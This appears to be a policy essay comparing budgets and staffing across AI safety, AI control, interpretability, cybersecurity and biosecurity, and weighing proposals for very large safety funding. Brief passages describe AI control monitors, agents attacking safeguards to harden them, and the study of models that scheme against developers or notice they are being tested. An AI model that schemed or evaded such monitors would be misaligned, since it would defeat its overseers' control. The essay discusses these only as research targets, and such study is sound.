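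In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a 2026 online discussion, Braun wished that the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and complained that jobs and funding discourage this. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because the people working on it could have done other work instead. Shlegeris added that the ambition had made the research worse, and wished that people had turned to practical problems earlier or made more careful claims about their progress.

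Shlegeris's view comes partly from experience, since Redwood worked on interpretability before it turned to AI control. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recall that their team developed a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a model does, and that explanations proposed by other researchers got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt also spent a long time trying to explain how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. The models used a huge number of small rules of thumb, which Greenblatt found no simple way to describe. Greenblatt concluded that researchers often pick behaviour that is easy to explain, find one of the mechanisms behind it, and don't check how much of the behaviour that mechanism accounts for.

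Shlegeris now thinks that Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically", at least in that period. The team's first experiments on AI control took two or three people about four months and helped start a field whose methods AI companies now use. Arb Research's estimates imply that moving 20 people from reverse engineering to AI control would have cut the reverse engineering workforce by 10% to 20%. Control had an estimated 5 to 50 full-time equivalents, so it would have grown by at least 40%.

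But those 20 people might not have moved. Some of them probably came to AI safety because they found interpretability fascinating, and might otherwise have studied something unrelated to safety. Redwood's results also came from one team and mostly from small models, although Greenblatt doubts that larger ones are much easier to explain. Redwood also has a stake in the question, because it recruits for AI control from much the same pool of people. And Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research can be good for reasons other than its original goals.

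Many interpretability researchers have already changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to solve. In one of its examples, an Anthropic team altered a model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested. This approach is close to the attitude that Shlegeris wanted people to adopt earlier. It needs fewer breakthroughs than fully explaining a model, and a funder can see sooner whether it works.

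Braun, who works on methods for taking models apart, continued to defend ambitious research, including some interpretability. Braun's examples are attempts to solve fundamental problems, such as explaining why deep learning works. Braun doesn't count applying an existing technique to a new problem as ambitious. Ambitious proposals are hard to fund because they usually have no short-term milestones and often come from people without a record that funders can easily judge. Braun didn't think grantmakers could necessarily fix this, and suspected most research fields have the same problem.

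Somebody from Coefficient Giving replied that, over the previous year, the funder had made at least $40 million of grants for mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees, by people who know the alignment literature well. That is about a ninth of what it committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, though the two periods may not match. The $40 million can't include Resolution's grant, which is four times as large. The reply weakens the claim that funders avoid ambitious research, at least for mathematical approaches, but it doesn't cover everything Braun had in mind.

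The two complaints are compatible, since interpretability may have attracted too many people and other ambitious research too few. Arb Research's estimates of 1 to 10 FTEs for many theoretical agendas are consistent with this. But Shlegeris would not use the money to correct the imbalance as Braun might, and couldn't name an ambitious research direction that the field should encourage more.

Braun's complaint about jobs drew less disagreement. Steven Byrnes, whom Braun admires for his ambitious and unusual research programme, could probably earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Resolution promises salaries well above what non-profits and universities normally pay, but it won't match the equity a leading AI developer can offer.

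## Cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the six fields compared

Cybersecurity and biosecurity are far larger than the four fields described so far, but their total budgets are a poor guide to how much is spent on reducing the dangers of advanced AI.

### World spending on cybersecurity

The research company Gartner forecasts that organisations around the world will spend about $247.5 billion on information security in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog. A year earlier, Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar figure of $244 billion for 2026.

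ISC2, an association that certifies security workers, put the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024. Gartner's forecast probably leaves out most of their pay, because it covers what organisations buy. At an assumed average salary of $60,000 a year, their pay would total $330 billion, more than the whole forecast.

Gartner (2025) attributed the increase in spending partly to the growing use of AI by both attackers and businesses. But when a bank buys a better email filter because criminals now write scam messages with AI, it is mainly protecting itself. Only a small part of the $247.5 billion can be going towards protecting the most advanced AI models.

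### Protecting AI models from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's safeguards. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its weights may fill only a few terabytes, which fit on ordinary storage drives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because a careful thief would try to avoid detection. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the FBI arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI in October 2026.

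In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels that is the usual way to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. The times in the table come from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) and are measured from July 2026.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time an AI company would need |
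|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobby hackers, and untargeted attacks by more skilled groups | Not given |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Not given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 2 to 3 years |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | At least 5 years, with government help |

SL5 is much harder to achieve than the other levels because of the scale of the attack. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit trying to make this level achievable, has published a first draft of a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a single operation could involve 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Attackers on that scale can simultaneously hack computers, bribe or threaten staff, and tamper with equipment before it arrives.

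The draft therefore requires a network with no outside connections, in windowless rooms with shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out. People would enter through double-doored vestibules and always work in pairs. The weights would sit in an even more restricted area, where only tested and approved software can run. The connection out of this area would be physically too slow to copy a model out quickly. At one megabit a second, for example, one terabyte would take about three months to copy, which would give guards time to notice even if every other defence had failed.

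These rules would seriously burden an AI company. Researchers couldn't write and run code freely next to the weights, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would have to work this way.

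### Why the highest level may need government help

Private companies can buy thick walls and better software, but they can't run a counterintelligence service. Gekker and colleagues think SL5 also requires secure government sites and secret information about what foreign spies are doing. Companies also have limited powers to investigate their own staff, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks could ever be good enough. A government check can take months or years, and many of the world's top AI researchers might not pass, since nearly half are originally from China, according to one estimate quoted by AI Frontiers.

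Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for this level of security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in a company's AI system to exploit in wartime. The flaw would harm the company's country in a war, but it wouldn't affect the company's profits until then. A company that alone spent heavily on security would also fall behind its competitors.

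Researchers disagree about how soon SL5 is possible. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The five-year minimum from Gekker and colleagues would mean mid-2031 at the earliest. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that engineers could build today with proven technology, but these facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software and very limited connections. That might suit a military user, but an AI company that trains new models and changes its code every day would need a facility that is much harder to build.

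### The people and money in AI security

The Task Force had about 40 people in May 2025, when Thiergart described it at a conference (*Security*, 2025). By March 2026 it had a technical group of 100. Many of them work for AI companies, governments or data-centre firms and presumably give the Task Force only part of their time. Even if all 100 worked on it full-time, the attack they are planning for would involve ten times as many people. The count excludes security staff at AI companies, who protect models along with email, laptops and everything else. There appears to be no public figure for what these companies spend protecting their models.

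The only public cost estimate for SL5 seems to come from Nevo, who writes in a proposal for a national programme that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". This puts AI security within the definition of Manhattan Project scale, but Nevo doesn't explain the figure or state how much of it is for security. A large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars without any special protection. If security added 10% to the cost of a $50 billion facility, security would cost $5 billion, and the other $50 billion would pay for computing that somebody might have bought anyway.

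Nevo would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, and begin full-scale construction only after those succeed, so most of the money would come last. But one reason not to wait too long is that developers are planning hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres a year. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that security is cheaper to include at the start than to add later, and that some features can't be added later at all.

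Many other useful projects in AI security are cheap. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who also ranked the field's priorities. The leaders ranked a website that collects reliable security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, and one person or a small team could start it. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important, but that mostly needs decisions by senior officials, which a larger research budget wouldn't produce.

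These estimates aren't independent. Nevo provided the cost estimate, led the study that defined the levels, and is a senior author of the paper by Gekker and colleagues. Three of the paper's other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations. The authors disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had affected the conclusions.

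### Biosecurity budgets

In the United States, most of the money for medicines and supplies against biological threats goes through the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department. Its 2026 budget is $3.7 billion, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. This includes $1 billion for BARDA, an office that pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests, and $850 million for Project BioShield, which buys them. Another $1 billion is for the national stockpile of emergency supplies.

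ASPR and the other health department agencies that do related work published a joint budget proposal in July 2026, asking for $53.3 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. If funding stayed flat, they would get $20 billion over the three years, or about $6.7 billion a year. The proposal covers natural disease and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as biological attacks, so not all of the $6.7 billion would go to biosecurity.

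This request for $53.3 billion over three years is easily on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Most of the increase is for BARDA, whose budget would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026, a figure that seems to include Project BioShield, to $13.7 billion in 2027. The agencies say the proposal reflects their professional judgement, but they would also receive the money. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that the proposal lacks a cohesive plan for emergencies.

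Congress is unlikely to provide anything close to this. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $105 million more for ASPR's work on medical countermeasures, which is less than 1% of the increase that the agencies want for BARDA alone. For 2026, the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, asked for $1.4 billion for BARDA in its *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), but BARDA got $1 billion, slightly less than the $1.015 billion it had in 2025.

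Funding in the rest of the world is also well below what health officials have asked for. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost all countries together about $31 billion a year and require about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year to help, started with about $1.4 billion in pledges.

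Philanthropists provide much less biosecurity funding than governments. Coefficient Giving, one of the main philanthropic funders, announced in 2026 that it was urgently expanding its biosecurity work. It expected to give a little over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Even if it gave biosecurity the same amount, that would be less than a third of ASPR's budget.

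### Which biosecurity work matters most for AI

A vaccine or drug usually works against one disease or a few related ones. If AI helps someone design a new pathogen, existing stockpiles may contain nothing that works against it. Early detection, protective equipment, and screening of DNA orders depend less on knowing the threat in advance. Governments spend only a small part of their biosecurity budgets on these measures, whose costs are very different from those of a vaccine programme.

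Protective equipment is the easiest to estimate. Assuming a reusable respirator with spare filters costs $40, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. That is about what ASPR wants for the entire national stockpile in 2027. Most of this would be a single purchase, although the filters would need replacing as they age. The US has neglected that kind of maintenance before. The stockpile gave out most of its respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government had largely failed to replace them when COVID-19 arrived.

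Early detection, by contrast, requires laboratories to keep testing samples every year, including many years in which they find nothing. Screening DNA orders is probably the cheapest of the three, since it mainly requires software and a few experts to review suspicious orders. Getting every supplier to do it is harder. A criminal needs only one company that doesn't check, so a law requiring screening might achieve more than a large grant.

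### Earlier calls for a Manhattan Project

People have called for a Manhattan Project in both fields before. In 2005 Bill Frist, a surgeon and the Republican majority leader of the US Senate, called for one against bioterrorism. In response, Anderson's *A Manhattan Project for Bioterrorism* examined how the original had worked. The original project had a clear goal, a decisive test of success and technically competent leaders. Biodefence has no equivalent of the first atomic test, because a vaccine against a possible attack may be stored for decades without anybody learning whether it would have been enough.

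Congress had already started Project BioShield in 2004, a year before Frist's call. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Hardly anybody else would buy a new anthrax vaccine, so the government promised to be the customer, normally paying only on delivery.

The first big contract failed. In 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled the contract in 2006, after VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial. A promise to pay on delivery was of limited help to a small company that first had to fund years of expensive development. Large drug companies could afford the development but mostly weren't interested.

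Congress responded in 2006 by creating BARDA, which pays for development, and by allowing some payments before delivery. BioShield later had successes, including a smallpox vaccine that health workers used in 2022 against mpox, a related disease. ASPR (2026) still lists BioShield as a separate programme, more than 20 years after it began. Its $850 million for 2026 is more than the original average of $560 million a year, but probably slightly less after inflation.

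The government also prepared for natural outbreaks. In late 2005, when many people feared that bird flu would spread between humans, President Bush asked for $7.1 billion, and Congress initially approved $3.8 billion. But Frist never got spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. BioShield's entire ten-year fund was only about a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost in 2008 dollars, so its history is better evidence about how to pay for countermeasures than about what a true crash programme would achieve. Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine programme, is a closer comparison.

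Cybersecurity had a similar appeal in 2015, the year the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. In early 2016 President Obama proposed $19 billion of federal cybersecurity spending for the following year, an increase of about a third. The proposal included a $3.1 billion fund to replace old government computer systems. Congress created such a fund in 2017 but started it with only $100 million. Federal networks remained vulnerable. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had entered several agencies' networks through an update to widely used software.

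### The six fields side by side

The table gives the best available figure for each field, but some figures measure different things. For example, the AI verification figure is all spending to date, while the cybersecurity figure is spending for one year.

| Field | People | Money | Date | Source | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verification | About 15 full-time engineers | Less than $20 million in total to date | August 2026 | *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* | Policy researchers, and chip companies' own work |
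| AI control | 5–50 FTEs | About $35 million a year for Redwood Research, the best-documented group | 2025 (people), 2026 (money) | Arb Research; Coefficient Giving | AI companies' internal spending |
| Interpretability | 122 FTEs to a few hundred | No separate total | 2025 | McAleese; Arb Research | Many academics and company staff |
| Alignment | About 600 FTEs, including interpretability and some other technical safety work | $351 million from one funder, for technical safety, security and field-building | 2025 | McAleese; Coefficient Giving | AI companies' internal spending |
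| Cybersecurity | About 5.5 million | $247.5 billion a year | 2024 (people), 2026 (money) | ISC2; Gartner, via Software Strategies Blog | Most salaries, and any separate figure for AI security |
| Biosecurity | No reliable world total | About $6.7 billion a year from US health agencies | 2026 | CIDRAP | Other countries, armed forces and private companies |

The differences are so large that even big errors in the counts wouldn't change the order much. If there were ten times as many verification engineers as estimated, there would still be more than 30,000 cybersecurity workers for each one. The order of the four young fields is less certain, because they share staff and nobody knows how much AI companies spend on each.

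### What an equal split would mean

If a government or a group of donors divided $30 billion equally among the six fields over four years, each field would get $5 billion, or $1.25 billion a year. At $500,000 a year per staff member, including computing and equipment, this would pay for 2,500 people in each field.

AI verification would get 2,500 people, more than 160 times its present number of engineers. One year's money would be over 60 times everything the field has ever spent, and would pay for more than 90 projects the size of the one Milton proposed to the British government. AI control would gain 50 to 500 times as many people as it had in 2025. Interpretability would grow to about 21 times its present size if the lower count is right, or about 9 times if it already has 300 people. Alignment and interpretability together would get 5,000 new people, about eight times the roughly 600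 who worked on all technical AI safety in 2025.

The same money would barely affect cybersecurity as a whole. The 2,500 new workers would increase its workforce by less than 0.05%, and the world spends $1.25 billion on information security about every two days. But if all 2,500 worked on protecting AI models, they would outnumber the SL5 Task Force's technical group by 25 to 1. In biosecurity, $1.25 billion a year would add about 19% to what the US health agencies would get if their funding stayed flat, which is useful but only about a ninth of the extra money they asked for.

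Nobody should divide the money this way, because the fields need different things. Verification would receive its $5 billion long before there were enough engineers to spend it on, while the same sum might pay for only a small part of one full-scale SL5 data centre. The assumed $500,000 a person is also wrong for most of the fields. An interpretability researcher who runs large experiments could cost far more, and a biosecurity budget might go mostly on vaccines and respirators, with few new staff. A sensible funder would begin with what each field could use in its first year and increase the amount as people, designs and customers became available.

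## The case for spending billions at once

Some people in AI safety think there is no time to build up the fields gradually. They want funders to commit billions of dollars a year now, even if some of it goes to waste. Early proposals were for one large institution, but more recent ones are mostly for many large grants, often to pay for AI systems that do research rather than for staff.

### The first proposals

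In 2022, Guillaume Corlouer proposed an institute where hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers would work full-time on alignment. The proposal, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, is one paragraph long and doesn't estimate the cost. At $500,000 a person, 1,000 people would cost $500 million a year. The institute could have been several times larger than the whole field of technical AI safety was in 2022, by McAleese's count.

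Corlouer wanted the institute to have as much computing power as the top AI companies and to offer their best capability researchers competitive pay. Each researcher who moved would add to alignment research and slow down the company they left. One reader found the idea interesting but warned that the Manhattan Project might be the wrong comparison, because people associate it with offensive weapons. The reader suggested CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a more peaceful one.

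The best-known plan came a year later from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond called for the project in a Politico essay, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), and detailed it a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Hammond thought normal government procedures were too slow. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected an AI system that could compete with a typical graduate on most tasks in about 2040, but within two years they had moved that date to 2026.

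The project would have five functions:

- bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules
- build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks
- compel the companies to work together on safety, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities
- let academics and other outsiders study the insides of large models
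- provide computing for the government's own AI models

Companies could keep selling and improving products based on existing models. For anything slightly more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. They could carry out the riskiest training runs only in the government's data centres.

Hammond also wanted the government to build dangerous models on purpose. It would train systems "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies, so that researchers could look for deception or power-seeking years before anyone could sell such a system. Hammond accepted that this might create a superintelligence, but preferred to find out under guarded conditions. If the results were bad enough, they would be solid evidence for shutting down AI development.

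The price was "several billion dollars". Hammond put the Manhattan Project's cost at $24 billion in present-day money and called this "pocket change for the US government", about a sixth of what it had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic. A few billion dollars would have bought a big lead in 2023, when the highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, but it wouldn't today, given the scale of the data centres developers are planning. The secure facilities might also cost more than Hammond expected, if Nevo's estimate for the highest security level is right.

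Ten days after the Politico essay, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the technology entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt called for a Manhattan Project for alignment in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*. Rosenblatt wanted it to pursue many unconventional lines of research at once, because nobody knows which will work.

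Rosenblatt also argued that the best alignment research makes AI systems more capable, so the project would help the US stay ahead of China. That argument may persuade a government that cares mainly about the race. But research that makes AI more capable could also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving the project less time to do its work.

### Grants of $100 million for automated research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, makes the current argument in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. Hobbhahn thinks that very powerful AI is probably coming soon, and that funders should take this possibility seriously even if they are unsure. Hobbhahn calls their spending over the past five years "far too conservative" and wants them to aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field within the next two to three years.

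The lower figure is no longer radical, because Coefficient Giving alone was on track to commit more than that in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. At $50 billion a year, however, the field would spend as much each year as the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money, by the higher estimates.

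Hobbhahn supports higher salaries and faster growth for existing organisations, but doesn't think these can use enough money in time. Hiring and training people takes years, whereas a group with a working method could buy more AI labour almost immediately. The proposed grants would therefore pay for "pipelines", in which AI systems do most of the steps in a research task. For example, AI agents might search a model for signs of misalignment and pass the most serious ones to a human expert.

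The money would come in stages:

| Stage | AI labour and computing | Staff and other costs | Total | What the group must show to get more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | That spending more on the pipeline produces more safety |
| 2 | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million | That this continues at larger sums, with little or no decline in returns |
| 3 | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million | That returns are still good, in which case the project might grow to $1 billion |

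Before the first stage, the funder and the group would agree on a measure of safety and how much it has to improve. The group would then plot this measure against the money spent. One possible measure is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned patterns that an interpretability tool finds inside a model and that a human expert agrees are serious.

This plan is more cautious than the title suggests. A funder would risk $5 million before seeing any results and $19 million before deciding on the largest payment, although the second and third stages might be only a few months apart. The share of funding for AI labour and computing rises from 60% to 93%. In the third stage, the $8 million for staff and other costs might support fewer than 20 people, so a shortage of researchers would matter much less than it does for an ordinary grant.

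Companies, non-profits and universities could all apply, but every recipient would have to publish enough detail for others to benefit. A successful group might then help AI companies adopt its method, join one of those companies, or start a business based on the method.

Hobbhahn considers monitoring and AI control the most obvious candidates. Researchers can insert artificial failures into records of real AI agents to produce millions of examples for training a monitor. They can also have one set of AI agents attack a safeguard while another set improves it. Both tasks have a clear score, which helps AI agents make progress without much supervision. Other candidates are automated audits, which put a model in realistic situations to see whether it misbehaves, and tools that search a model's internals for misaligned concepts.

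The most valuable project might be to automate conceptual research, such as working out how a model could scheme against its developers. Hobbhahn found AI models surprisingly weak at this compared with programming, and expected many such grants to fail early. Success could also help capability research, since a model that reasons better about alignment may reason better about other vague problems. Grant recipients would have to be careful about what they publish and willing to stop if the work helped capabilities more than safety.

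Hobbhahn has an interest in the proposal because Apollo is developing a commercial monitoring product and would be an obvious applicant. But Hobbhahn discloses this, and the requirement to publish would limit how much a company could keep to itself.

The biggest risk is that a group improves its score without making AI safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. One reader pointed out that even a well-behaved model needs a concept of terrible behaviour to recognise it, so a tool could find thousands of alarming patterns in a safe model. Hobbhahn accepts that this might happen to every measure, but replies that funders would learn from the failure and could stop. For that to work, somebody would have to notice the failure before the third stage.

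Commenters on *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* raised other problems. One asked why an outside group should do this work when teams inside Anthropic or OpenAI have better models and more computing power. Another worried that each group would work alone to raise its own score and share little along the way. A third pointed out that funders are short of staff, so time spent on these grants would leave less for other grants.

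Hobbhahn doesn't name a project that is ready for the third stage. Spending $1 billion in a year would take about nine grants of $108 million, and spending $50 billion would take more than 460. The proposal is therefore a good argument for testing whether automated safety research works at scale, but a weaker one for spending at the top of Hobbhahn's range.

### What else very large sums could buy

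*Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* argues for planning how to use large sums before they arrive, because funding can change suddenly. ("Notkilleveryoneism" is a half-joking name for work to prevent AI from killing everyone.) People tend to assume that funding will stay roughly the same. Many expected money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to last, until the company collapsed in 2022. Funding could also rise suddenly, and a donor with a new fortune would need projects to choose from.

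In November 2025, an AI safety writer posted a list of such options, with rough guesses of how much money most of them could absorb. The writer thought much better opportunities were available at the time and meant the list for when those ran out.

| Option | How much it could absorb |
|---|---|
| Rewards for AI systems that report misaligned behaviour in themselves or other agents | Almost unlimited |
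| Salaries high enough to bring AI company employees into safety work | $7 billion a year |
| Computing for safety experiments | About $100 million a year |
| Computing for AI agents that do safety research | Almost unlimited, once they are good enough |
| Payments to AI companies for cheap safety measures, such as better physical security at data centres | No figure |
| Publicity about the dangers of AI | $500 million a year |
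| Masks for everyone in the US | About $3 billion |
| US residence permits for foreign safety researchers | $100 million |

The yearly figures add up to $7.6 billion, more than 90% of it for salaries. The writer imagined paying 50 exceptional people $100 million a year each, to match what Meta had offered some AI researchers, and 200 more junior people $10 million each. Even the writer called this extremely optimistic. Meta's offers apparently didn't attract many of the very best people, who already had plenty of money and were often loyal to their employers. Some might also find safety research less enjoyable, or not be very good at it.

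The salary figure is also a poor guide to how much research the money would buy. One $100 million salary would cost nearly three times as much as all 60 projects in UK AISI's Alignment Project. A funder might still want to pay it if the person would otherwise spend the year making AI more powerful. By the same reasoning, the funder might pay capability researchers to do only slightly useful alignment research, or nothing at all. That could use up tens of billions of dollars a year. To spend more, the funder would have to start buying whole companies.

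The other figures are easier to defend. Researchers outside AI companies mostly told the writer they had enough computing power, but those inside found it very valuable to have far more. The outsiders may not have thought about what they could do with it. The largest American public awareness campaign the writer could easily find, an anti-smoking campaign, cost about $80 million a year. Coca-Cola spends about $4 billion a year on advertising, but the writer feared that a safety campaign on that scale would backfire. The mask figure is based on three $3 masks for each of 350 million people. The residence permits for about 100 researchers would cost $1 million each.

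AI labour deserves more weight than it had on the list, where it was dismissed as something that didn't yet work, because AI systems have since become much better at research. Rewards for AI systems that report misbehaviour are less certain. People had tried them only in a couple of small experiments, and there is little reason to spend billions on them until somebody shows that larger rewards produce more honest reports.

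The list contains nothing for AI verification, and its only biosecurity item is masks. Hobbhahn's proposal is mostly for alignment, interpretability and AI control. Hammond's would cover more of AI security but not vaccines or disease detection. Their arguments for urgency could apply to all six fields, but neither provides a plan for funding all six at this scale.

### The premises of the argument

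The case for spending very large sums now depends on four main premises: time is short, safety research lags behind capability research, unspent money loses its usefulness, and some waste is acceptable. The last is partly a value judgement. The other three are empirical, but nobody can check a forecast about AI before the spending decision is due.

**Time is short.** Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society, may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI programming agents, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience with the tools. But the grantmaking head is uncertain, and thinks most of the funder's work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer.

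Funders shouldn't necessarily plan mainly for powerful AI arriving soon, even if it might. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work takes a long time to pay off. Building up AI safety research in China, for example, is more valuable if powerful AI is further away, while detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if it is close. A funder who spends everything on the urgent work would neglect slower projects that also need to start now.

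*How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), from the non-profit funding platform Manifund, estimates that spending on AI is 100 to 1,000 times spending on AI safety. Its ranges for 2025 are $100 billion to $500 billion for advanced AI and $100 million to $500 million for safety, which allow a ratio anywhere between 200 and 5,000. The safety range also looks low, because it leaves little room for AI companies' own safety spending on top of Coefficient Giving's commitments.

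The spending gap is real, but it doesn't show how much safety research is needed. A data centre for millions of customers costs more than a proof that a training method is safe, even if the proof is just as important. Better evidence would be a list of problems that researchers won't solve in time at their present rate. The list would also show which of them more money could help solve sooner.

**Money becomes less useful the longer it goes unspent.** *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by somebody who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues that "a dollar deployed in 2026 can get you things a dollar in 2028 cannot." New organisations need years to earn trust, and students need time to become researchers. Political opportunities also pass. The essay urged donors to act before the US midterm elections, which are now over. Coefficient Giving agrees that organisations need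 time to hire and plan, and thinks money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a mathematical model to estimate how fast donors should spend. Corlouer had proposed the alignment institute earlier that year. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers, or save it and earn interest. The faster the funder spends, the less each extra dollar achieves. For every possible arrival date of AGI, the model multiplies the chance of that date by the chance that things would go well, given the research and influence built up by then. It then finds the spending schedule that gives the highest sum across all dates.

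The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. Each date is a median, so AGI is as likely to arrive before it as after it.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

All of these rates are higher than the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought donors were spending. The rates support giving faster, but not giving everything at once. The model starts with $4 billion, so even 35% is only $1.4 billion a year. A funder with ten times as much should spend at a much higher rate. If safety is hard and AGI is far away, the funder should save more, because small sums would barely improve the chance of success.

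The inputs are guesses, and the model assumes that returns to spending diminish in the same way throughout. That assumption matters a great deal for automated research. If AI systems will be much better researchers in a year, the same money may buy far more research then, which weakens the case for spending heavily on AI labour now. Hobbhahn's early stages mostly avoid this problem, since groups need to build and test their pipelines before they can use better models.

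**Some waste is acceptable.** If the alternative is a catastrophe, it may be worth funding ten failures to get one project that works. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that starting new projects requires a high tolerance for failure, and that donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late. The Manhattan Project paid for several competing ways to make bomb material.

But failed projects use up researchers' and grantmakers' time as well as money, and a badly chosen one could damage the reputation of others or speed up capability research. A funder therefore has to decide how much harm to risk, as well as how much money. Coefficient Giving has moved much closer to the urgent view, but still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones.

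The argument also depends on money being able to buy useful safety work at this scale. Its supporters know this is uncertain, so Hobbhahn's grants begin with a test. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start ambitious safety organisations, describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress".

### One central project or many large grants

Supporters of large-scale spending disagree about who should be in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that governments were much more involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications than they have been in AI. Hammond's plan would give government a much larger role in AI. Unlike a grant-maker, a government can require rival companies to share their plans and can protect a secret site. But it would need new legal powers, and a mistake by the project's leaders could affect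 the whole field.

Private funders can make large grants immediately and support groups that disagree with each other. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that Coefficient Giving and Longview already have too much influence over which ideas get money, and calls for many independent donors who take different risks. A single research programme under one director would make that problem worse, unless the director funded rival approaches, as Rosenblatt wants.

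Good projects often wait three to six months for a grant decision, according to *We need unhobbled donors*. To speed up decisions, Coefficient Giving now requires approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Another problem, according to Manifund, is that funders usually pay what a project costs rather than what its results are worth, so there is little reward for unusually valuable work.

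A central project makes most sense for work that needs legal authority or one very expensive facility, such as testing dangerous models in a secure data centre. Many separate grants suit alignment and interpretability better, because nobody knows which approach will succeed. A government could do both, and Hammond's plan allowed for this by including research competitions, temporary organisations for specific problems, and a say for existing safety groups in what the project studied.

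## The cases for growing in stages and for spending on adoption

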